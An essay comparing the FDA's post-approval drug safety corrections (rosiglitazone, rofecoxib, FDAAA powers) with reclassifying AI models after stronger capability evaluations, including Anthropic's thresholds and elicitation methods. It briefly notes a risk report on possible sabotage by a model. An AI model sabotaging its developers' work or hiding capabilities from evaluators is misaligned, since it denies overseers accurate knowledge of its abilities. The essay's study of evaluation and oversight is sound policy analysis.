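# Drug approval withdrawal after post-market evidence as a precedent for reclassifying AI models

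## What drug approvals and AI capability findings have in common

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It bases each decision on tests in a few hundred or a few thousand people, and many more patients then take the drug. Occasionally, later evidence contradicts the decision. Patients develop a side effect that did not appear in the trials, or a better trial shows that the drug does not do what the first one suggested. By then, doctors prescribe the drug routinely and its maker relies on the income, so the agency has to reverse an approval that many people already depend on.

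Companies that develop advanced AI models face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the tests do not find the ability, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Someone may later test the same model with better tools or more patience and find that it had the ability all along. By then, the model has been in wide use under safeguards based on a wrong finding.

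The FDA has decades of practice in correcting its own decisions, which makes it a natural precedent for reclassifying AI models. "Precedent" here means an example to learn from, since no court or regulator has to treat an AI model as it would a drug. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also treated the agency as a source of lessons rather than a road map in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute observed that the FDA's power over a company peaks just before a drug reaches the market, and that its ability to act and its record of success both drop significantly afterwards. If that is right, the FDA is weakest at correcting decisions after a product's release, which is the part of its work most similar to reclassifying AI models.

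### How a drug reaches the market

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the American system for drugs "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. This firm is the sponsor, the company that applies for a drug's approval and holds it afterwards. It need not be the company that discovered the molecule. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the system would suit advanced AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define.

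Before the first trial in people, the sponsor sends the FDA its animal data and study plans, and the agency has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the trial phases for patients. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients with the disease and lasts up to two years, mostly to gather safety data and plan the next phase. In Phase 3, the sponsor tries to show that the drug works, using 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. About 70% of drugs get past the first phase, 33% past the second and 25 to 30% past the third. Multiplying these rates gives six or seven drugs past Phase 3 for every hundred that enter Phase 1.

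A sponsor whose drug gets through clinical trials files a new drug application, which includes all the results from animal studies through Phase 3 and a proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers then have six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data.

The U.S. legal test for whether a drug works is "substantial evidence". *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that would let such experts fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. A well-controlled study can separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and observer bias.

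For decades, the FDA normally interpreted the requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness as two successful trials. In February 2026, two of the agency's top officials announced that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would normally be enough (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency issued draft guidance in June, open for comment until 22 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the confirmatory evidence could come from trials in a related disease, from other drugs in the same class or from records of how the disease progresses without treatment.

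Under the usual statistical bar, a useless drug has a one in forty chance of passing a trial by luck. Suppose sponsors test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial each yields 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass do nothing. Requiring a second, independent success reduces the false ones to fewer than one, but also rejects nine more drugs that work. The draft guidance acknowledges that the usual bar may be too low for a drug that had little chance of working to begin with. Confirmatory evidence now has to replace the second trial, and how well it does so will affect how many approvals the FDA has to revisit.

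The FDA approves a drug only for an indication, meaning a particular disease and group of patients, and with a label, the prescribing information on uses, doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe a drug outside its indication, but, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) explains in *Prescription drug product submission*, companies may not promote such uses. The FDA also judges safety relative to the label. Its June 2026 draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, states that all drugs have adverse effects, so a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks under the labelled conditions of use.

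### What approval trials miss

Regulators can approve a drug in good faith and still miss a serious harm. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) describes the evidence expected for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions: about 1,500 people treated in total, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline states that this evidence is not expected to detect harms rarer than about one case in 1,000 patients.

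Drug trials can miss rare harms because they enroll too few patients. If 100 patients take a drug for a year and none suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate all 100 would escape it about one time in twenty. A harm that affects one in 1,000 patients has a 22% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,500. If it appears once, nobody can tell it from the illnesses that patients would have had anyway. The National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) gives the example of a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection of infants. The vaccine slightly raised the risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, by roughly one case per 51,000 to 68,000 infants. Large trials before licensing missed this. Researchers would have had to vaccinate more than 150,000 infants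 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case.

Drug trials can miss slow harms as well as rare ones. A harm that takes two years to develop will not show in a one-year study, however many people join it. The FDA acknowledges that trial patients also differ from the people who take the drug later. The agency writes in *Step 5* of its patient guide that having complete safety information at the time of approval is "impossible".

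Safety findings after approval are common, and most of the resulting corrections change the drug's label and leave its approval in place. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injury, cites earlier research in which about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a label. It also cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a market withdrawal within 25 years. Between 2011 and 2020, the FDA gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval, an earlier route for serious diseases that relies on indirect signs of benefit. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of them later drew some safety action, typically about two years after approval, but only two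 left the market for safety reasons.

### What an AI capability finding is

A dangerous-capability test, which developers usually call an evaluation, gives a model tasks that stand in for a danger nobody wants to test directly. One early benchmark at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The public log of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's tests had lacked basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in steps before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. Anthropic thought the risk of having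 seriously underestimated its models was low, and it may have been right, but the technique can matter a great deal. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts will usually look incapable to a tester who tries once. Over 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, which is the relevant figure if an attacker can try 50 times and recognise a good answer.

Testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model falls under stricter duties. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework built on such thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026 version) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological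 weapons with catastrophic potential. For models above that threshold, the company plans to keep filters that block dangerous exchanges, restrict who may bypass them, pay outsiders to look for ways around them, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A model would cross a separate threshold, for AI research, if, among other possibilities, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

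A below-threshold finding is a conclusion that a model does not reach a threshold. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, such a finding let the company release the model under its ordinary standard if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place before release, or interim measures if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had conceded in 2024 that it could not use its methods to predict confidently how far a model was from a threshold.

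AI capability findings can be tentative. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice, it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if it had found that the model crossed the threshold. That seems a sensible response to an uncertain finding, but the company was not required to do it.

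Companies have set most of these duties for themselves and can rewrite them. For instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. But legislators have started to build on the frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

### Where the two correspond

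The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Drugs | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | The FDA rules on a sponsor's drug; under company policies the developer rules on its own model |
| Clinical trial | Capability evaluation | A trial samples patients; an evaluation samples tasks and methods |
| Approval | Below-threshold finding | Approval permits sale; the finding spares a model extra safeguards |
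| Confirmatory trial, which must show whether an accelerated approval was right | Repeat test with stronger elicitation | The trial is a condition of the approval; a repeat test may be voluntary |
| Withdrawal, the legal end of an approval | Reclassification, a move into a stricter category | A reclassified model can stay in use under tighter rules |

The fourth and fifth rows have a basis in drug law. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*, the grounds for withdrawing an approval include "tests by new methods" and tests by methods that did not seem reasonably applicable when the drug was approved. Congress foresaw that testing methods might improve while the drug stayed the same. An AI model is in much the same position when its weights have not changed but it fails a test that did not exist at its release. The FDA need only find that the old and new evidence together no longer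 show the drug to be safe, and does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

Drug approval is a claim that someone has shown a benefit, while a below-threshold finding is a claim that an AI model lacks an ability. This difference affects the whole comparison, because a sponsor with too little evidence must keep its drug off the market, whereas a developer whose tests find little has, on the face of it, grounds to release its model.

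Drug reviewers also look for harms and hope to find none, but the FDA approves a drug because its benefits are worth its risks, not because it is harmless. Negative results are also more informative for drugs than for AI capabilities. If a hundred patients take a drug without a serious reaction, that puts an upper limit of about 3% on the risk, because the next patients should resemble the last hundred. A hundred failed attempts to draw out an ability from a model put a similar limit on the chance that the same method will work next time, but they don't limit what an untried method might draw out.

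## How safety problems are detected and drug labels changed after approval

After a drug goes on sale, the FDA learns about its harms from reports of suspected side effects, insurance records, studies it orders the sponsor to run, new analyses of old trials, and foreign regulators. The faster sources generally provide weaker evidence. A cluster of reports can raise a suspicion within weeks, but a trial that could confirm it may take five years, and the FDA often has to decide what to tell doctors in the meantime.

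### How much a clean trial rules out

Suppose 5,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If each patient's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^5000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 1 in 1,667. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. When a study of n patients finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. A drug with a risk at that bound could cause no liver failure in the trial and then about 600 cases in its first million patients.

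Few drugs get a trial of that size. According to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs*, most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases, the bound is 1 in 333, and it covers only harms that appear within those six months. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number supporting each approval fell steadily. Since 2017, the most common number has been one.

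The rule of three does not help detect harms that are also common without the drug. Some patients in any large trial of a diabetes drug will have heart attacks whether or not they take it, so researchers have to determine whether the treated group has more of them. Detecting such an increase takes far more patients than spotting a rare injury, because three extra heart attacks among older people with diabetes would look like chance, while three cases of liver failure in healthy young people would alarm any reviewer.

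### Reports of suspected side effects

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused an injury can report it to the FDA or to the sponsor. The sponsor has 15 days to report to the FDA any serious reaction that the label does not mention. The FDA keeps the reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System, and its analysts search this database for injuries reported more often with one drug than with others.

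The database might hold 1,000 reports about one drug, 30 of which name a particular injury, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 200 of which name the same injury. The injury accounts for 3% of the first drug's reports and 0.2% of the rest, so the reporting ratio is 15. An analyst would then read each of the 30 reports to check whether the injury began soon after the first dose and went away when the patient stopped taking the drug.

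A reporting ratio of 15 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by 15, because the reports do not show how many people took it. If 10,000 did, the 30 cases amount to 1 in 333, which might justify withdrawing the drug. If 3 million did, they amount to 1 in 100,000, and the same number of people might have suffered the injury without the drug. Many injuries also go unreported, and the share varies from drug to drug.

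The ratio can change even when the danger stays the same. If a news story prompts 30 more people to report old cases, the ratio rises from 15 to 29. If instead the drug also causes nausea and draws 9,000 reports of it, the ratio falls from 15 to 1.5, although just as many patients have suffered the injury. Reports are most useful for detecting injuries that are severe, unusual and rare in people who don't take the drug, and they are nearly useless for showing that a drug is safe.

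The FDA also depends on companies to forward the reports of harm they receive. Everhart and colleagues studied manufacturers' late reports about medical devices, which have their own reporting rules. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) quotes a researcher who observed that late reports tended to arrive all at once, with a large share in a single month. The researcher took this as a sign that some companies had been holding on to the information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

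A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has one advantage over drug regulators, because it can count how many people use the model and how often, and so calculate an incident rate from the number of incidents. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights for others to run.

### Insurance records

In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching the health records of 25 million people by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The system, Sentinel, relies mostly on insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. The insurers keep their own data. The FDA sends each of them the same computer program, which counts how many patients filled a prescription and how many later went to hospital with a given diagnosis, and the insurers send back the totals. Sentinel gives the FDA the number of people who took a drug, which the reporting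 database does not.

The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. FDA staff then used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the standard drug for decades. Bleeding in the gut and brain was roughly twice as common on warfarin. Doctors had probably been less likely to report bleeding on warfarin because they expected it.

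That comparison itself made dabigatran look safer than it was. In 2014, the FDA finished a larger study, using a better method, of 134,000 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65. Patients on dabigatran had 28% more major bleeding in the gut than patients on warfarin. But they had only about a third as much bleeding inside the skull and fewer of them died, and the FDA kept the drug on the market.

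Claims data can make a drug look safer or more dangerous than it is, because doctors choose who gets which drug. A new drug will look safe if they give it to healthier patients and dangerous if they save it for patients for whom everything else has failed. Analysts can adjust for age and past diagnoses, but insurers seldom know who smokes, how overweight a patient is or what a blood test showed. Americans also change insurers often, so a harm that takes ten years to develop may never appear in the same file as the prescription. Sentinel can show fairly quickly that a drug does not double the rate of a common harm, but a 20% increase could easily come from differences between the patients.

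### Ordered studies, reanalysis and regulators abroad

A randomised trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the drug. It gives the FDA the strongest evidence it can get about a harm that is common even without the drug, but it is also the slowest and most expensive way to get evidence. It may also be unethical, since doctors would have to assign patients to a drug they already suspect of causing harm. A study that the FDA orders a sponsor to carry out after approval, whether a randomised trial or something simpler, is called a post-marketing requirement, while one that the sponsor agrees to do without being ordered is called a post-marketing commitment.

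Outsiders can also use meta-analysis, which combines the results of many existing trials, to detect a risk that each trial was too small to show. This is cheap and quick, and it does not depend on the sponsor's support. But a meta-analysis can only include harms that the original trials recorded, and trials designed to measure blood sugar, for example, may have recorded heart attacks carelessly. Researchers must also decide which trials to include and how to treat trials in which no cases occurred, and a borderline result can depend on these choices.

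Regulators in other countries sometimes see a problem first because a drug went on sale there earlier or because doctors there use it differently. Often, though, they are reviewing the same trials as the FDA. In that case, a foreign ban is evidence of how other experts weighed the risks, but it adds no new patient data.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

Before 2007, the FDA could require a sponsor to study its drug after approval in only three situations, and otherwise had to ask the sponsor to do so voluntarily. The three situations, listed in the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, were accelerated approvals, studies in children that the sponsor had postponed, and drugs approved on animal data because human trials would be unethical.

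The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) allowed the FDA to order a study to assess a known serious risk, follow up a sign of one, or look for one that the available data suggest might exist. The agency may order a study only if side-effect reports and claims data will not answer the question, and a clinical trial only if a simpler study will not. The FDA now uses this power routinely. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one post-marketing requirement.

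FDAAA also set deadlines for negotiating label changes. A sponsor may strengthen a warning on its own initiative, but before 2007 it could also drag out negotiations over a warning the FDA wanted, as happened for more than a year with the painkiller rofecoxib. Now, once the FDA notifies a sponsor of new safety information, the sponsor has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it refuses. If the FDA disagrees, they normally have another 30 days to talk. The FDA then has 15 days to order the change, and the sponsor has 15 more to comply. The process should take about 90 days, or less if the FDA decides that public health requires it.

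FDAAA lets the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, when a boxed warning would not be enough. The requirements range from a leaflet for patients to strict limits on who can get the drug. These limits can require doctors to enroll in a programme, pharmacies to obtain a certificate or patients to take a pregnancy test before each refill. A REMS lets the FDA keep a dangerous but useful drug available to the patients who need it most. The nearest AI equivalent is probably restricted access, in which a developer offers a risky capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

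### Studies that arrive late

The FDA can order studies more easily than it can get sponsors to carry them out. Before the amendments, sponsors had not started 899 of the 1,259 studies they had promised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many drug studies not begun, FDA says*. The FDA counted only 31 of the 1,259 as "delayed" because it uses that word only for studies that have missed a date in their schedule. It calls a study that nobody has begun "pending" until its start date passes.

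Matters improved slowly after 2007. Kevin Fain, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that the number of studies not yet started had fallen from over a thousand to 775 by 2011, or about 44% of those the FDA expected. Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies that the FDA had ordered in 2009 and 2010. By 2017, sponsors had not started 20% of them and were late with another 9%, according to The Rheumatologist.

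The FDA caused part of the early backlog itself. Congress required it to review all 1,636 studies that were still open when FDAAA became law. Its drug centre oversaw 1,551 of them. At the first review, 565 of those had a final report that the sponsor had submitted but the FDA had not yet signed off. By the end of 2024, only 34 of the 1,636 remained open, but many had closed without producing the promised answer. The drug centre had closed 406 of its studies, about a quarter, by releasing the sponsor from the duty to complete them. The FDA does this when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the approval has formally ended.

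*FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives more recent figures. In September 2024, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (by coincidence, the same total) were on schedule, or 70%. These included 236 requirements issued that year that were pending or just under way and had hardly had time to fall behind. Without them, the share is 65%. The 316 requirements that the FDA set in 2018 are more revealing. Six years later, sponsors had fulfilled 112 of them and were late with 75.

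The FDA does not always know how a study is going, because sponsors sometimes file their required annual progress reports late or not at all. Its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 750 reports due in fiscal year 2024, of which 583 arrived on time, 66 arrived late and 101 did not arrive that year. A sponsor that misses a deadline for an ordered safety study without good cause breaks the law, but industry advisers told Undark, in *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, that the FDA had never fined a company for failing to do a promised study.

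In September 2026, KFF Health News published its own analysis of the FDA's data, *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026), which found hundreds of studies behind schedule. One was a safety study of the autoimmune drug Tavneos, which had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients four years after the drug's approval. These findings are compatible with the FDA's report that most studies are on schedule, because if 70% of 1,636 requirements for drugs are on schedule, about 490 are not.

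A study published two months earlier is much more encouraging. Siebert and colleagues looked at 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 and found that sponsors had completed 76 of 88 post-marketing trials (86%) by the end of 2023. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, adds that sponsors had published results from 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials. The completion rate is somewhat suspect, because only 59 of the 370 drugs had a trial that qualified for the analysis, whereas nearly nine in ten new drugs carried a requirement in the earlier sample from 2009 to 2012. Siebert and colleagues must have counted a much narrower set of studies, which may well be easier to finish. The gap in publication is more worrying, because doctors would most want to read the unpublished safety trials.

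### How often a new drug turns out to need a warning

Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and found that about a third later needed a significant safety action. They counted withdrawals for safety, new or stronger boxed warnings, and safety communications, which are public notices about a newly found risk. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Biologics and psychiatric drugs had more events than other products.

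A newer study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the 2007 amendments sped up safety actions. It counted the same kinds of event for 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA had acted on 130 of them, or 23%, after a median of 12 years. Withdrawals remained rare, at 1.4%, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

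The results on FDAAA are hard to interpret. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 21% of the products approved before the amendments took effect and 14% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the whole period, Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action. But among products with an action in their first five years, the median time to the first one was 3.1 years for those approved before the law and 1.8 years for those approved under it. They suggest that the timetable for label changes could explain this. That is plausible, but other things changed over the same years, and the study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

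Drugs with an FDA-ordered safety study from the start reached their first safety action in about a third of the time other drugs took. The studies can't be credited with all of the difference, because the FDA orders them for drugs it already worries about. Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long. Fewer people take these drugs, so a rare harm has fewer chances to appear, and the longer time doesn't show that they are safer. An AI model with few users could keep a clean record for the same reason.

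These percentages depend on what researchers count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018. Within a median of 6.7 years, 69% of them had at least one safety-related label change, but only 14.5% received a boxed warning or were suspended or withdrawn. The FDA stopped sales of just one, the leukaemia drug ponatinib, which causes dangerous blood clots. It allowed the drug back two months later because a narrow group of patients could still benefit.

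Serious warnings often begin as milder ones. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that new boxed warnings appeared at a rate of 3.4% a year in this large family of biologics. For 14 of the 19 boxed warnings, the label had already carried an ordinary warning about the same harm, typically for three or four years, so a doctor who read labels closely would usually have had some notice.

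### Whether doctors act on new warnings

Many doctors don't read labels closely, so a stronger warning may not protect patients. In 1998, the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could stop the heart in patients who had certain other illnesses or took certain other medicines. The sponsor sent letters to doctors across the country. Smalley and colleagues (2000) checked prescriptions at three sites and found that 26%, 30% and 60% of users should not have been taking cisapride in the year before the change, compared with 24%, 28% and 58% in the year after. The sponsor stopped general sales in the United States in 2000.

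Other warnings have had effects well beyond the patients at risk. In 2003 and 2004, the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use then fell, relative to the earlier trend, by about 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults and 14% among older adults, although the first warnings did not concern adults. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22% among adolescents. They took this as a sign of more suicide attempts, perhaps because depressed teenagers were going without treatment. Completed suicides did not change, and critics replied that poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. Still, it is difficult to explain the fall in prescribing among adults as the result of doctors reading the label carefully.

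Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk warnings and found similarly mixed results. Some warnings had a large and immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. News coverage and the ease of switching to another drug seem to matter a good deal. To follow cisapride's warning, doctors had to check each patient's other medicines and illnesses, which takes more effort than no longer prescribing a drug at all. An AI developer that publishes a new warning about a model should expect no better compliance, but it can also change the model's behavior, whereas a drug company can't change pills it has already sold.

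### Rosiglitazone, a correction that the FDA took back

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, for type 2 diabetes in 1999 because the drug lowers blood sugar. Blood sugar is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the benefits patients care about, such as avoiding heart attacks. Nobody had shown that rosiglitazone prevented heart attacks.

In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials, many of which they found on a website where GSK posted its results. They counted 86 heart attacks among about 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among about 12,300 patients on other treatments. They compared the groups within each trial, then combined the comparisons, and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. They used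 this method because the trials differed in how they divided their patients and in how sick those patients were. Simply adding up the groups would have made rosiglitazone look slightly safer, with heart attacks in 0.55% of its patients against 0.59% of the others.

That was an alarming result for a drug that millions of people took, but it was fragile. The lower end of the interval was almost at zero, and a difference of a few heart attacks could have erased the finding. Most of the trials were short, and few were designed to record heart attacks. Prescriptions still dropped sharply. In November 2007, the FDA added a boxed warning about heart attacks that also described the evidence as inconclusive.

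The FDA could weigh the meta-analysis against a large trial, GSK's RECORD, but many experts distrusted the trial. RECORD assigned 4,447 patients to either rosiglitazone plus one standard diabetes drug or two standard drugs, and followed them for more than five years. It found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart disease. However, doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking, which could have influenced which events they reported, and an FDA reviewer found cases that the trial's staff seemed to have handled in rosiglitazone's favour.

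In July 2010, the FDA asked 33 outside advisers what to do about rosiglitazone. Twelve wanted it off the market, ten wanted restrictions, and most of the rest accepted warnings or no change. That September, the FDA chose restrictions. On the same day, Europe's regulator, which had much the same evidence, suspended sales. The FDA (2011) set out the details of its restrictions the following May. Doctors and patients had to enroll in a programme, and from November 2011 only certified mail-order pharmacies could supply the drug. New patients qualified only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had decided with their doctor against taking pioglitazone, rosiglitazone's closest rival.

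The FDA also stopped a trial, called TIDE, that might have settled the matter. GSK had planned to compare rosiglitazone with pioglitazone in some 16,000 patients, but many experts thought it unethical to put people on a drug under such suspicion. Instead, the agency told GSK to have independent experts re-examine RECORD. A team at Duke University went back to the patient records, searched for events that the first investigators had missed, and judged each event again without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The FDA ordered this review, called re-adjudication, in the same decision as the restrictions, which gave it a way to find out whether the restrictions were a mistake. A developer that moves an AI model into a stricter category on uncertain evidence would benefit from ordering a similar review at the same time.

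The Duke team largely confirmed the original result. It found no significant difference between rosiglitazone and the standard drugs in the risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief*. The estimated risk was 5% lower on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 22% lower to 17% higher. In June 2013, two FDA advisory committees recommended modifying the restrictions, and in November the agency lifted most of them. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency's explanation that "our level of concern is considerably reduced." The FDA ended the REMS completely in a later notice, *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines*.

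By then the decision hardly mattered to patients. AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot* reported that most doctors had moved on to other drugs and that GSK would not say whether it planned to market rosiglitazone in the United States again. The scare had a more lasting effect on other companies, because from December 2008 the FDA asked sponsors of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in cardiovascular risk before approval, and usually a 30% increase afterwards. This meant trials with thousands of patients.

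The FDA had good reason to think the danger from rosiglitazone was smaller than it had feared, but the evidence does not quite show that the 2007 signal was a false alarm. The agency said the RECORD data "do not confirm" that signal, which is weaker than saying they refute it. For heart attacks alone, the original RECORD report had 64 cases on rosiglitazone and 56 on the other drugs, an increase of 14% with an interval from 20% lower to 63% higher. The 43% increase estimated by Nissen and Wolski falls well within that range.

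GSK later opened its patient-level data to outsiders, and Wallach and colleagues (2020) used them to repeat the meta-analysis. Across 33 trials, they estimated a 17% increase in the odds of a heart attack, which could be due to chance, and a 54% increase in the odds of heart failure, which chance could not easily explain. The patient records also included heart attacks that were missing from the published summaries. The FDA had added a boxed warning about heart failure in 2007, and it stayed on the label throughout.

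## Rofecoxib, from first warning to withdrawal

The FDA had been through a more damaging case before rosiglitazone came under suspicion in 2007. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, as Vioxx, in May 1999, and within a year a large trial had linked it to heart attacks. Merck kept selling it until 30 September 2004, while the company, the FDA and outside cardiologists argued about what the trial meant.

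### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps platelets, the blood cells that form clots, stick together. Blocking both relieves pain but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so Merck had to sell it on safety.

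Researchers also had reason to fear that rofecoxib would cause heart attacks. Blood vessels release prostacyclin, a substance that stops platelets from clumping, and COX-2 helps to make it. By blocking COX-2, rofecoxib might remove some of that protection while the platelets went on working normally. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004) includes testimony from two researchers who had read Merck's internal documents. In November 1996, company scientists predicted more heart trouble on rofecoxib than on older painkillers. A few months later, they discussed leaving people with weak hearts out of a trial. One warned that if the trial also excluded people who took aspirin, which prevents clots, heart attacks in the rofecoxib group might "kill the drug".

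The FDA approved rofecoxib for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual pain. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) says the evidence at approval covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. But Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told senators that the agency's own medical review covered 3,629 patients on rofecoxib, only 752 of whom had taken an ordinary dose for more than a year.

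In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate on rofecoxib was three times as high, but this is weak evidence of harm, because if the drug had made no difference, the placebo group would still have had one event or none about 23% of the time. The FDA's medical officer wrote that a larger database was needed to determine whether rofecoxib raised the risk, but the agency approved the drug without one.

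### VIGOR and the naproxen hypothesis

Merck had already started a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and excluded people who were taking aspirin or had recently had heart trouble. Half the patients took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took a common dose of naproxen. The trial followed them for a median of nine months.

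Psaty converted the trial's results into outcomes for 1,000 patients treated for a year. Compared with naproxen, rofecoxib would prevent 24 ulcers, bleeds and similar events, about eight of them severe, but patients would have six more heart attacks. In the trial, 20 patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. A broader count of clot-related events, which included strokes and unstable angina, was 45 on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen.

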